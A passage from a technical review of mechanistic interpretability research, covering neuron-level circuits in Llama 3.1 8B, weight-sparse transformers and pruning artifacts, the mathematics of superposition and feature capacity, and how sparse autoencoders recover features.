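Researchers average each quantity over many inputs. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points in the whole model and by 1 point in the fully ablated model. If it leads by 4.6 points with the circuit alone, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If it leads by 1.4 points in the rest of the network without the circuit, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.1. When both scores are high, the circuit can do the task but so can the rest of the network, so the researcher has found only one of several ways the network can do it.

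### Verb agreement in about 200 neurons

Until recently, most researchers who traced detailed circuits in language models used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because they believed circuits made of neurons would be too large. Arora and colleagues made neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits by changing which quantity they called a neuron and how they calculated attribution.

Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and a benchmark of incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with "secretaries". Each sentence was paired with a version that switched the subject between singular and plural. The measure $m$ was the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong forms of the verb. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers ranked the nodes by attribution on 300 pairs, took the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and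 tested it on 40 other pairs. They counted the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two nodes. To ablate a node, they set it to its average activation.

The first change, measuring MLP neurons instead of the MLP block's output, caused the hundredfold reduction in circuit size described earlier. With this change, neurons did only somewhat worse than SAE features.

The second concerned attribution. The standard method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original, calculates the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average gradient by the total change. It needed ten backward passes here and can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP, which needs one. RelP runs the model normally and then, for the backward pass only, treats the nonlinear parts as fixed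 multipliers. Attention patterns, for instance, keep the values they had on that sentence. The score is

$$\text{attribution}(v)=\Delta v\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences.

Llama's MLP neurons multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so RelP needs a further correction. With the nonlinear function fixed, the product behaves like $x^2$. At $x = 3$, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the output. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever it passes through such a product, which keeps credit from doubling at every MLP block along a path.

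With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 were enough to control the verb. Neuron circuits were then about as small as SAE circuits. Activations also worked better than MLP outputs without paired sentences and in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers ran the final tests on the original model, so RelP's approximations could affect which neurons they chose but not how well those neurons performed.

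The wiring among these few neurons was still complex. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections among the top thousand neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Verb agreement is a simple task, and a list of 200 neurons doesn't explain how a model performs it. The researchers therefore tried a question with an intermediate step: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier work at Anthropic had found that a Claude model first retrieves Texas and then its capital, Austin. That work used cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's MLP blocks with a larger set of sparsely active units.

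After excluding 12 neurons that were active in every task, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution scores in the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. Using automatically written descriptions, they picked out 23 of these and sorted them into six groups, for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying Austin. Steering any group except "states" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, since there would be no reason to expect it if the model had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

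They then scaled one neuron from the "say a capital" group by factors between 0 and 2 on all 50 questions in their dataset. In most cases this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

The replication in neurons is useful because transcoders can misdescribe a mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that transcoders can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations with the same output. Neurons are part of the model itself, so using them avoids this error. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 remain mostly unexplained. A small circuit can also turn out to be a collection of special rules.

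### One task or every input

A neuron can play a clear part in one task and do something unrelated elsewhere. One neuron in the agreement circuit takes negative values on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive values on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese plural verbs meaning "to be able to". Another takes positive values on the English word "it" and negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. An experimenter who tested only English sentences would miss how these neurons respond to other languages.

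*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and used an automated test of how well the inputs that activate a unit can be told apart from others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. When Gemma 3 4B predicted a translation of the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons in one layer and had no dedicated neuron for the colour. The circuit result therefore fits with polysemanticity, since a task may depend only on the highest activations, where neurons score well.

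Context also makes neurons harder to describe. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced neurons' activations back to earlier words and found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain them only in the first three layers. They group and describe the neurons in a circuit automatically, using both the words that activate each neuron and its effects on the output. This makes circuits easier to summarise, but each description applies only to the prompts the researchers traced.

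### Transformers with most of their weights at zero

Another approach is to train a network so that its circuits are easy to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. When each neuron has so few connections, a concept can't easily spread across many neurons.

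The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they trained an on-off switch for each node to remove as much of the model as possible while keeping task error below a fixed limit. They held switched-off nodes at their average activation, and the remaining nodes formed the circuit. At the same task error, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary, or dense, models with the same general prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

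One of these circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer produces one signal that indicates an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where this second signal determines the closing mark.

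A more complicated circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Because averaging is a poor way to count, Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a list twice, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it only once. Both attacks worked, and the second also worked on the complete model before pruning and on dense models of similar ability. These results support the explanation much more strongly than a tidy diagram would, because it correctly predicted errors that nobody had used to build it.

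Even so, the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The third, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly interpretable. Some nodes in the string circuit kept a single meaning across all the training text, but others didn't.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights across the kind of text each model had trained on. They set one weight to zero and found where the model's predictions changed most. A language model wrote a short program to identify such places, and the researchers restored the weight only in the places the program selected. A weight passed if this recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, while restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent. The program could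 not select more than half of the text. On new text, about 15 and 10 per cent of nonzero weights in two sparse models passed reliably. The figure was 1.5 per cent in a dense model with the same architecture as the second sparse model, and 0.4 per cent in a small Pythia model. Sparse training evidently helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that passes.

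Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights are more capable and have smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to become as capable as the best dense ones.

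### What pruning can invent

Small circuits may also result partly from the method used to find them. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the size advantage. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

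Pruning can do this because a large network offers many combinations of nodes to remove. Some removals cancel each other out, and others push the output in the desired direction. A normalisation step can also amplify whatever signal remains. In several of Drori's circuits, nodes functioned differently before and after pruning. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

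Another test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. On new sentences whose names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, so they did not reproduce what the full model was doing.

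Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori thinks averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training. It is also less of a problem for the bracket circuit, because the unpruned model failed on long lists, as predicted. A commenter on the post suspected that neuron circuits in ordinary models could have the same fault, but had not checked. Arora and colleagues' method is less prone to this fault because it ranks neurons by attribution instead of searching for the combination with the best score. High faithfulness alone would still not rule it out, so their steering results are important.

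### From readable networks to ordinary ones

The bracket attack also worked on dense models, which suggests that sparse and dense networks sometimes solve a task in similar ways, although different mechanisms can make the same mistake. To compare the models' internals more directly, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with maps called bridges that translate activations between them at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when to end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model uses information about quotation marks, but not that it calculates this information by the same steps as the sparse model, because the translated change would have much the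 same effect whichever steps the dense model used.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) investigated how a readable network might turn into an ordinary one. They limited activations instead of weights, in a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active for any token. A language model could describe these neurons well enough to predict with 87 per cent accuracy whether they would respond to new examples, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same prediction error and 50 per cent for guessing. Circuits for individual predictions needed a median of 12 neurons, but this is less impressive given that only 40 neurons in the whole model can be active for each token.

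The researchers then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for most of each dense neuron's behavior, and each sparse neuron's signal went mainly to about 20 dense neurons. One dense neuron combined a sparse neuron that led from "own" to parts of the body with another that led from "upon" to expressions of time. Polysemantic neurons should arise this way if ordinary networks are compressed versions of larger, sparser ones. However, the dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one, and ordinary networks are not, so the experiment shows that compression can produce such neurons but not that it did so in Llama or Claude.

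It may be safer to start with the network one wants to understand. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make attention sparse after ordinary training without increasing prediction error. The resulting circuits have fewer components. This method avoids the loss of capability, but it leaves the MLP neurons as they were, and the extra training may change the mechanism under study.

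The sixteenfold difference in circuit size is also hard to interpret, because counting connections can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Ordinary networks may need more connections because they have split one job into redundant pieces, as Kumar and colleagues would expect, or because many well-organised features share the same neurons.

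## How a layer can hold more features than it has neurons

How much features in superposition interfere with one another depends on how many are active at once and on how later layers read them.

### Three features in two dimensions

Take a layer with two neurons and give three features directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=(-\tfrac12,\,0.866),\qquad w_3=(-\tfrac12,\,-0.866).$$

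Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others. These values are enough to work out what happens when features with strength 1 are active.

| Active features | Activation vector | Readouts of features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, 0.866) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

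With one feature active, the interference on the other two is negative, so ReLU removes it and recovers all three values exactly. With two active, ReLU still picks out the right features, but at half their strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and the layer gives the same vector as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with one-third red and no green or blue gets the same vector as a salmon pink with full red and two-thirds each of green and blue. But if a colour can mix at most two of the three, each vector corresponds to only one colour.

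The coordinates also show why the neurons are polysemantic. The first neuron's activation is 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for each of the others, so it responds to all three. The second neuron ignores feature 1, rises to 0.866 for feature 2 and falls to −0.866 for feature 3. In the dog and snow example, a rotation gave each feature its own neuron again. Here no rotation can, because there are three directions and only two axes. (As in that example, the neurons must be able to go negative, since ReLU would turn feature 3 into (0, 0).)

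The benefit of sharing depends on how rarely features occur together, which is easy to calculate in an even smaller case. Shi and colleagues store two yes-or-no features in a single number $h$, with the first adding 1 and the second subtracting 1. ReLU($h$) recovers the first feature and ReLU($-h$) the second, unless both are active and cancel out, in which case each output is off by 1. If each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, the total expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature and always guessing that the second is absent gives an error of $p$. When each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs, sharing therefore reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. Sharing no longer reduces the error once $p$ reaches one half.

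When each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, the ReLU readout accounts for about 95 per cent of each feature's variance. A purely linear readout never accounts for more than half, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the next layer could recover almost perfectly.

### What small networks learn

These arrangements are possible, but would training find them? Elhage and colleagues tested this with small networks and artificial data, for which they knew the features in advance. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature strengths. Each strength is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $d$ numbers, with $d$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

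$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the network uses the same directions to write and read. The vector $b$ contains a constant for each feature. Training minimises

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how heavily errors on feature $i$ count.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to represent 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. When all the features were always active, the network represented the five most important at right angles to one another and dropped the other fifteen. As the researchers increased sparsity, making features active less often, the network represented more of them in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, often in pairs with opposite directions, and the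 most important ones did so at higher sparsity. A version without the final ReLU kept only the top five at every level of sparsity.

The reason is the same as in the hand-worked examples. If each of 20 features is active 1 per cent of the time, about nine in ten non-empty inputs have exactly one active feature. On those inputs, ReLU removes all negative interference. A negative constant in $b$ can also remove small positive interference. It weakens the true signal as well, but longer feature directions compensate for this. Without ReLU, every overlap adds error, even when only one feature is active, and an extra feature is never worth the interference it causes.

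The change from dropping a feature to sharing a dimension can be abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store two features in one dimension while they varied sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The network dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two in opposite directions, and the best solution jumped between these as the settings changed. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version without the constants and found another regime, in which the network can give two common and important features the same direction and confuse them. Several outside researchers reproduced the main results, but a team at Redwood Research found that the boundaries between regimes looked quite different with other activation functions.

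With many equally important features, the trained directions often formed regular shapes. The researchers measured each feature's share of a dimension by

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat{w}_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to length 1. For the three directions at 120 degrees, this is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3, and the three shares add up to the two available dimensions. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered around 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was at least partly peculiar to their set-up. Later work supports the suspicion. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model with a different loss that sometimes forms one large overlapping block where the original would form small shapes.

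Real features also tend to occur together or exclude each other, and this affects which ones share neurons. When features often occurred together, the toy networks placed their directions at right angles if there was room and close together otherwise. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. This fits the earlier explanation of why a vision network might use the same neurons for cars and dogs.

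None of these toy networks has a privileged basis in its middle layer, so nothing makes their features line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained another version with a ReLU on the middle layer. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature, and as features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic. At intermediate settings, both kinds of neuron appeared in the same network, much as they do in language models. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and displayed the one with the lowest loss, so these patterns show the best solutions found rather than the usual result of a single training run.

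### How many features fit

A plane has little room for a third direction, but in a space of thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are usually almost at right angles. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a simple version of the calculation. If every coordinate of every direction is $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ at random, the probability that any two of $n$ directions have a dot product larger than $\mu$ is at most

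$$n^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

With about 6,400 dimensions, there is a 99 per cent chance that every overlap among a million directions chosen this way is below 0.1. A billion directions would need only about 9,200 dimensions. The number of features a layer can hold with overlaps this small therefore grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

Interference adds up, so even small overlaps between pairs of features can produce a large error. If $k$ features are active and every overlap is at most $\mu$, the error on one readout can approach $k\mu$. With ten active features and overlaps of up to 0.1, the error could be as large as the signal. To guarantee an error below 0.1, this method needs overlaps below 0.01 and therefore a hundred times as many dimensions. In general, the number of dimensions it needs is proportional to $k^2\log n$.

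Garg and colleagues proved that no cleverer choice of directions avoids most of this cost if one linear map has to read every combination of $k$ active features within a fixed error. Their argument starts from a table that lists how strongly each readout responds to each feature. The entries on the diagonal should be close to 1 and the rest close to 0. But all the information passes through $d$ dimensions, which limits the table's rank, and a table this close to the identity matrix needs a high rank. If $d$ is too small, then, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then implies that some readout picks up interference from at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of these must push it in the same direction, and when those $k$ are active together their errors add up instead of cancelling. The number of dimensions must therefore grow at least as fast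 as

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k},$$

which is nearly quadratic in $k$. Adding a constant and an activation function to each readout makes little difference to this limit.

The proof shows that the next layer can read a feature stored as a direction in one step only if interference is low enough, which qualifies a common argument for expecting features to be directions. Garg and colleagues also show that the stored directions needn't be nearly at right angles to each other. They can even be almost parallel if readouts may use different directions from the stored ones and each readout is nearly at right angles to all the other features. This requires long vectors, but if all the vectors have length 1 and the error is small, the stored directions must again be nearly at right angles.

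Features need far fewer dimensions if the decoder estimates their strengths jointly. This problem belongs to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering long lists of mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. A standard method, basis pursuit, finds the list of strengths whose absolute values have the smallest sum, among all those that would produce the observed activations.

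The 120-degree example shows why this helps. When features 1 and 2 are active, the activation vector is (1/2, 0.866), and the ReLU readout gives both features half their true strength. The lists that produce this vector have the form $(1+t,\,1+t,\,t)$, because adding the same amount to all three features doesn't change the vector. If strengths can't be negative, the smallest sum comes at $t=0$, which gives the correct answer, (1, 1, 0). For suitable directions, including most random ones, basis pursuit exactly recovers every list of $k$ active features with a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, which is roughly linear in $k$ instead of quadratic.

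A neural network layer doesn't carry out such a search in one step, so this result is better evidence of what the activations contain than of what the next layer can use. But a layer may not need to handle every possible combination of features. With random directions, interference from different features tends to cancel. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), which studies networks in which many readouts share one stored vector, gives the typical interference as about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For ten active features in 6,400 dimensions, that is about 0.04, though the worst case is far larger. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that if a linear readout only has to succeed with high probability on a given set of active features, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log n$ is enough.

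Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for the toy model's own readout, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$. They used yes-or-no features and asked only whether the readout identified the active ones. If features are active at random and their directions are evenly spread with low overlap, the readout almost always succeeds with up to about $d/\log n$ active features. The limit is about $\sqrt{d}$ if it has to succeed on every combination of active features.

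One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to +1/7 or −1/7. When three features are active, interference can raise an inactive feature to at most 3/7 and lower an active one to no less than 5/7, so a threshold between those values always separates them. With four active, an inactive feature can rise to 4/7 and an active one can fall to 4/7, so the guarantee fails. This limit applies to the worst case, and the researchers display a combination of six active features that the readout still identifies correctly.

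The table compares these results, leaving out constant factors.

| How features are read | What has to succeed | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of $k$ active features | Between $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ and $k^2\log n$ |
| One linear map | A given combination, with high probability | $k\log n$ |
| Linear map, constant and ReLU | Every combination of yes-or-no features | $k^2$, or up to $k^2\log n$ for random directions |
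| Linear map, constant and ReLU | Almost all random combinations of yes-or-no features | $k\log n$ |
| Basis pursuit | Every combination, exactly | $k\log(n/k)$ |

The "exponentially many features" result assumes that the number of active features stays fixed as the total grows. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature is active in a fixed share $p$ of inputs, the number of active features grows with the total. The basis pursuit formula then limits the layer to about $1/(p\log(1/p))$ features per dimension, so the number of features can grow only in proportion to $d$. Making features ten times rarer, from one input in 100 to one in 1,000, raises this limit nearly sevenfold.

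### Storing features and computing new ones

Besides storing features and reading them back, a network combines them, for example "dog" and "snow" into "dog in snow". Combining features can need many more neurons than storing them.

Elhage and colleagues showed in small networks that features can share neurons during computation. They trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which takes two neurons per feature without sharing. A network with 40 neurons and 100 sparse features learned to share neurons between features. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others, so only their strongest activations would look monosemantic. Researchers have seen the same pattern in language models.

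Researchers worked out how two features in one small network could share a neuron without causing large errors. The neuron multiplied feature A by 2 and feature B by −1/2, and the output weights reversed the scaling, with 1/2 for A and 2 for B. Activating B disturbed the output for A only slightly. Activating A severely disturbed the output for B, but a second neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

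In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni and colleagues (2024) asked how much computation could share neurons in this way. Their test case takes $n$ yes-or-no features and computes the AND of every pair, so that one output means "dog and snow", another "dog and car", and so on. In their construction, each neuron adds up a random selection of the features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it activates only if at least two of its features are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both "dog" and "snow" shows whether both are present. If the picture contains a dog and a car instead, only the few of these neurons that also connect to "car" activate, and the average stays low. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trains small networks on the same problem and attributes the saving to sparsity, which lets the same weights serve unrelated calculations.

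For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons grows as $(\log n)^8$ if each input feature has its own axis, and roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ if the inputs are already in superposition. Both are much smaller than the $n(n-1)/2$ outputs when $n$ is large enough. But Shi and colleagues note that for a million features, $(\log_2 n)^8$ is already about 25 billion. The theorem shows that sharing neurons is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a useful size for a real network.

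In 2024 work that Shi and colleagues review, Adler and Shavit found a much larger gap between storage and computation. They considered a network design that can compute any ordered list of $M$ ANDs, depending on its parameters. Each of the $M!$ possible orders needs its own parameter setting, so the parameters must hold about $M\log M$ bits. For a million ANDs, this is about 18 million bits, and a single square layer with one bit per weight would need about 4,300 neurons. In general, a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision needs a width of at least about $\sqrt{M\log M}$, and Adler and Shavit constructed networks that come close to this limit. Storing the $M$ outputs takes only a width proportional to $\log M$, if few are active at once.

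Hänni and colleagues' result is consistent with Adler and Shavit's lower bound, even though it uses fewer neurons per AND than the bound allows. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so it needs no parameters to specify which ANDs to compute. The bound applies to a design that must be able to handle any list of ANDs, so a particular trained network could need fewer neurons.

When a network computes in several steps, small errors from one layer can grow in the next. To limit this, Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with layers that reduce the errors in the encoded features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports that this method can handle circuits of width about $d^{3/2}$, and that Adler and Shavit's networks approach $d^2$ by applying a threshold after each stage.

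All of these networks use weights that mathematicians designed. It is less clear whether training finds anything similar, and experiments described by Shi and colleagues show how easy it is to be misled. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

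Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried the task without the mixing and varied the loss. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. When they raised errors to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, the network spread its error over all the features. Each feature then used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. When they copied one feature's pattern of activations onto the neurons of another, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair tested. This is good evidence that the network computed with shared neurons. The comparison between losses also shows that the outcome depends on the loss, even when the task and number of neurons stay the same.

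Finding a computed feature in a network's activations is weaker evidence that the network learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues show that even suitable random networks make every pairwise AND readable if they are wide enough, so a probe for "dog and snow" can succeed even if the network never learned to compute that combination.

### A possible link to scaling laws

As language models get larger, their loss, a measure of prediction error, falls in a regular pattern called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that interference explains part of this pattern. They modified the toy model so that some features occur more often than others, and used weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, to control how many features the network stored. When they reversed the setting so that it lengthened short feature directions,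 the network stored nearly all the features.

When the network stored only the most common features, most of its loss came from the features it dropped. If the $i$-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the total frequency of the features dropped at width $d$ is roughly proportional to $d^{\,1-\alpha}$. How fast the loss falls with width therefore depends on the data, and the loss follows a power law only when the feature frequencies do.

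When the network stored nearly all the features, the loss came from interference. The squared overlap between directions spread evenly in $d$ dimensions averages about $1/d$, so the loss should halve when the width doubles. The toy networks followed this rule for a wide range of feature frequencies. When common features were much more common than rare ones, the loss fell faster, with an exponent near $2(\alpha-1)$.

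Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the model's final activations into predictions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/d$. They then subtracted a part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, and the rest fell as $d^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. Doubling the width $d$ would cut this remaining loss by about 47 per cent, close to the predicted 50 per cent.

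The match is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the cause. Tokens are only one kind of feature, and the researchers measured overlaps only in the final matrix, not in the layers where the model does most of its computation. Wider models in these families are also deeper, so width alone may not explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the losses due to width and depth may fall at similar rates. They also mention an earlier toy model in which many noisy parts of a network do the same job and their errors average out, which leads to the same $1/d$ rule. A better test would vary the interference in a language model of fixed size and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

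If the explanation is right, it supports one part of representational optimism, because wider models would store the same features with less interference. The rival explanation is that loss falls because the network has many copies of the same mechanism. That redundancy would be closer to the fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe.

### From toy models to trained networks

Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that sparsity encourages it. Their networks also reproduce the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons that researchers find in practice. But polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks too, but are much less certain that the geometric shapes will.

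In the toy experiments, researchers choose the features, their frequencies and their importance, and can look up each feature's direction in $W$. In a language model, they have to estimate the features from the activations, for example with sparse autoencoders. They also don't know how many features are active at once, so they can't use the capacity results to count the features in a layer. The formulas assume that every feature is a direction, which isn't always true.

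The training task also differs. Toy networks usually have to reconstruct every feature, with penalties the experimenter sets. A language model has to predict text, and a later layer may need only a rough signal or a combination of several features. The language model may therefore tolerate errors that the toy loss penalizes, or discard information the toy model would keep.

The basic toy model gives each feature one entry in the input and one direction in the layer, which is its most important limitation for the dispute over whole networks. Features can interfere, so the model can reproduce something like the entanglement that Kumar and colleagues describe. But it can't split one concept into several redundant copies, because the experimenters decide in advance what counts as a single feature. Separate counters for bricks and apples, for example, would be two features rather than two copies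 of one concept.

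## Recovering features from trained networks with sparse dictionaries

Researchers usually estimate a language model's features from its activations by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The result matters a lot to optimists, because their view requires clean directions behind the messy neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reproduce activation vectors taken from one place in a larger model. Between input and output, it has to represent each vector as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero.

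The first half of the SAE, the encoder, produces this list. For each entry $i$ in a dictionary of $F$ entries, it takes the dot product of the activation vector $x$ with a set of learned weights, adds a constant and applies ReLU:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

The resulting list of strengths is the sparse code. The second half, the decoder, gives each entry a direction $d_i$ in the model's activation space and adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

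$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Researchers treat each $d_i$ as a candidate feature. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert .$$

The first term penalises poor copies, and the second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total strength of the entries in the code. Penalising the number of active entries would be more natural, but this number doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, the SAE could reduce the penalty by making all the strengths tiny and all the directions very long.

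The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every active feature. If one feature is active with true strength $s$ and its direction has length 1, the loss for an estimate $f$ is $(s-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f=s-\lambda/2$. Barez and colleagues describe several newer designs that avoid this underestimation, including the top-*k* SAE, which keeps the *k* largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

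A one-step encoder also can't recover everything the activations contain. For example, three features can have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. To give feature 1 the right strength whether or not another feature is active, its encoder weights would need a dot product of 1 with its own direction and 0 with the other two. But the three directions add up to zero, so their dot products with any weights must too. A slower search such as basis pursuit can recover the right strengths when two of the features are active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the weaker method partly because they worried that a stronger one might recover features the model itself can't extract, whereas an SAE's encoder is much like one of the model's own MLP layers.

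If superposition is real, each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a set larger than the number of dimensions. An SAE with more entries than dimensions should then reconstruct the vectors accurately with few entries active. Each entry should have one meaning, and changing its strength should change the model's behaviour in line with that meaning. These three results would support superposition but wouldn't prove it, because an SAE can also find clean features without superposition. In the dog and snow example, an SAE with two entries could undo the rotation and find both features in a layer with enough dimensions for them. The size of the dictionary also doesn't prove superposition, because the experimenter chooses it.

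### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

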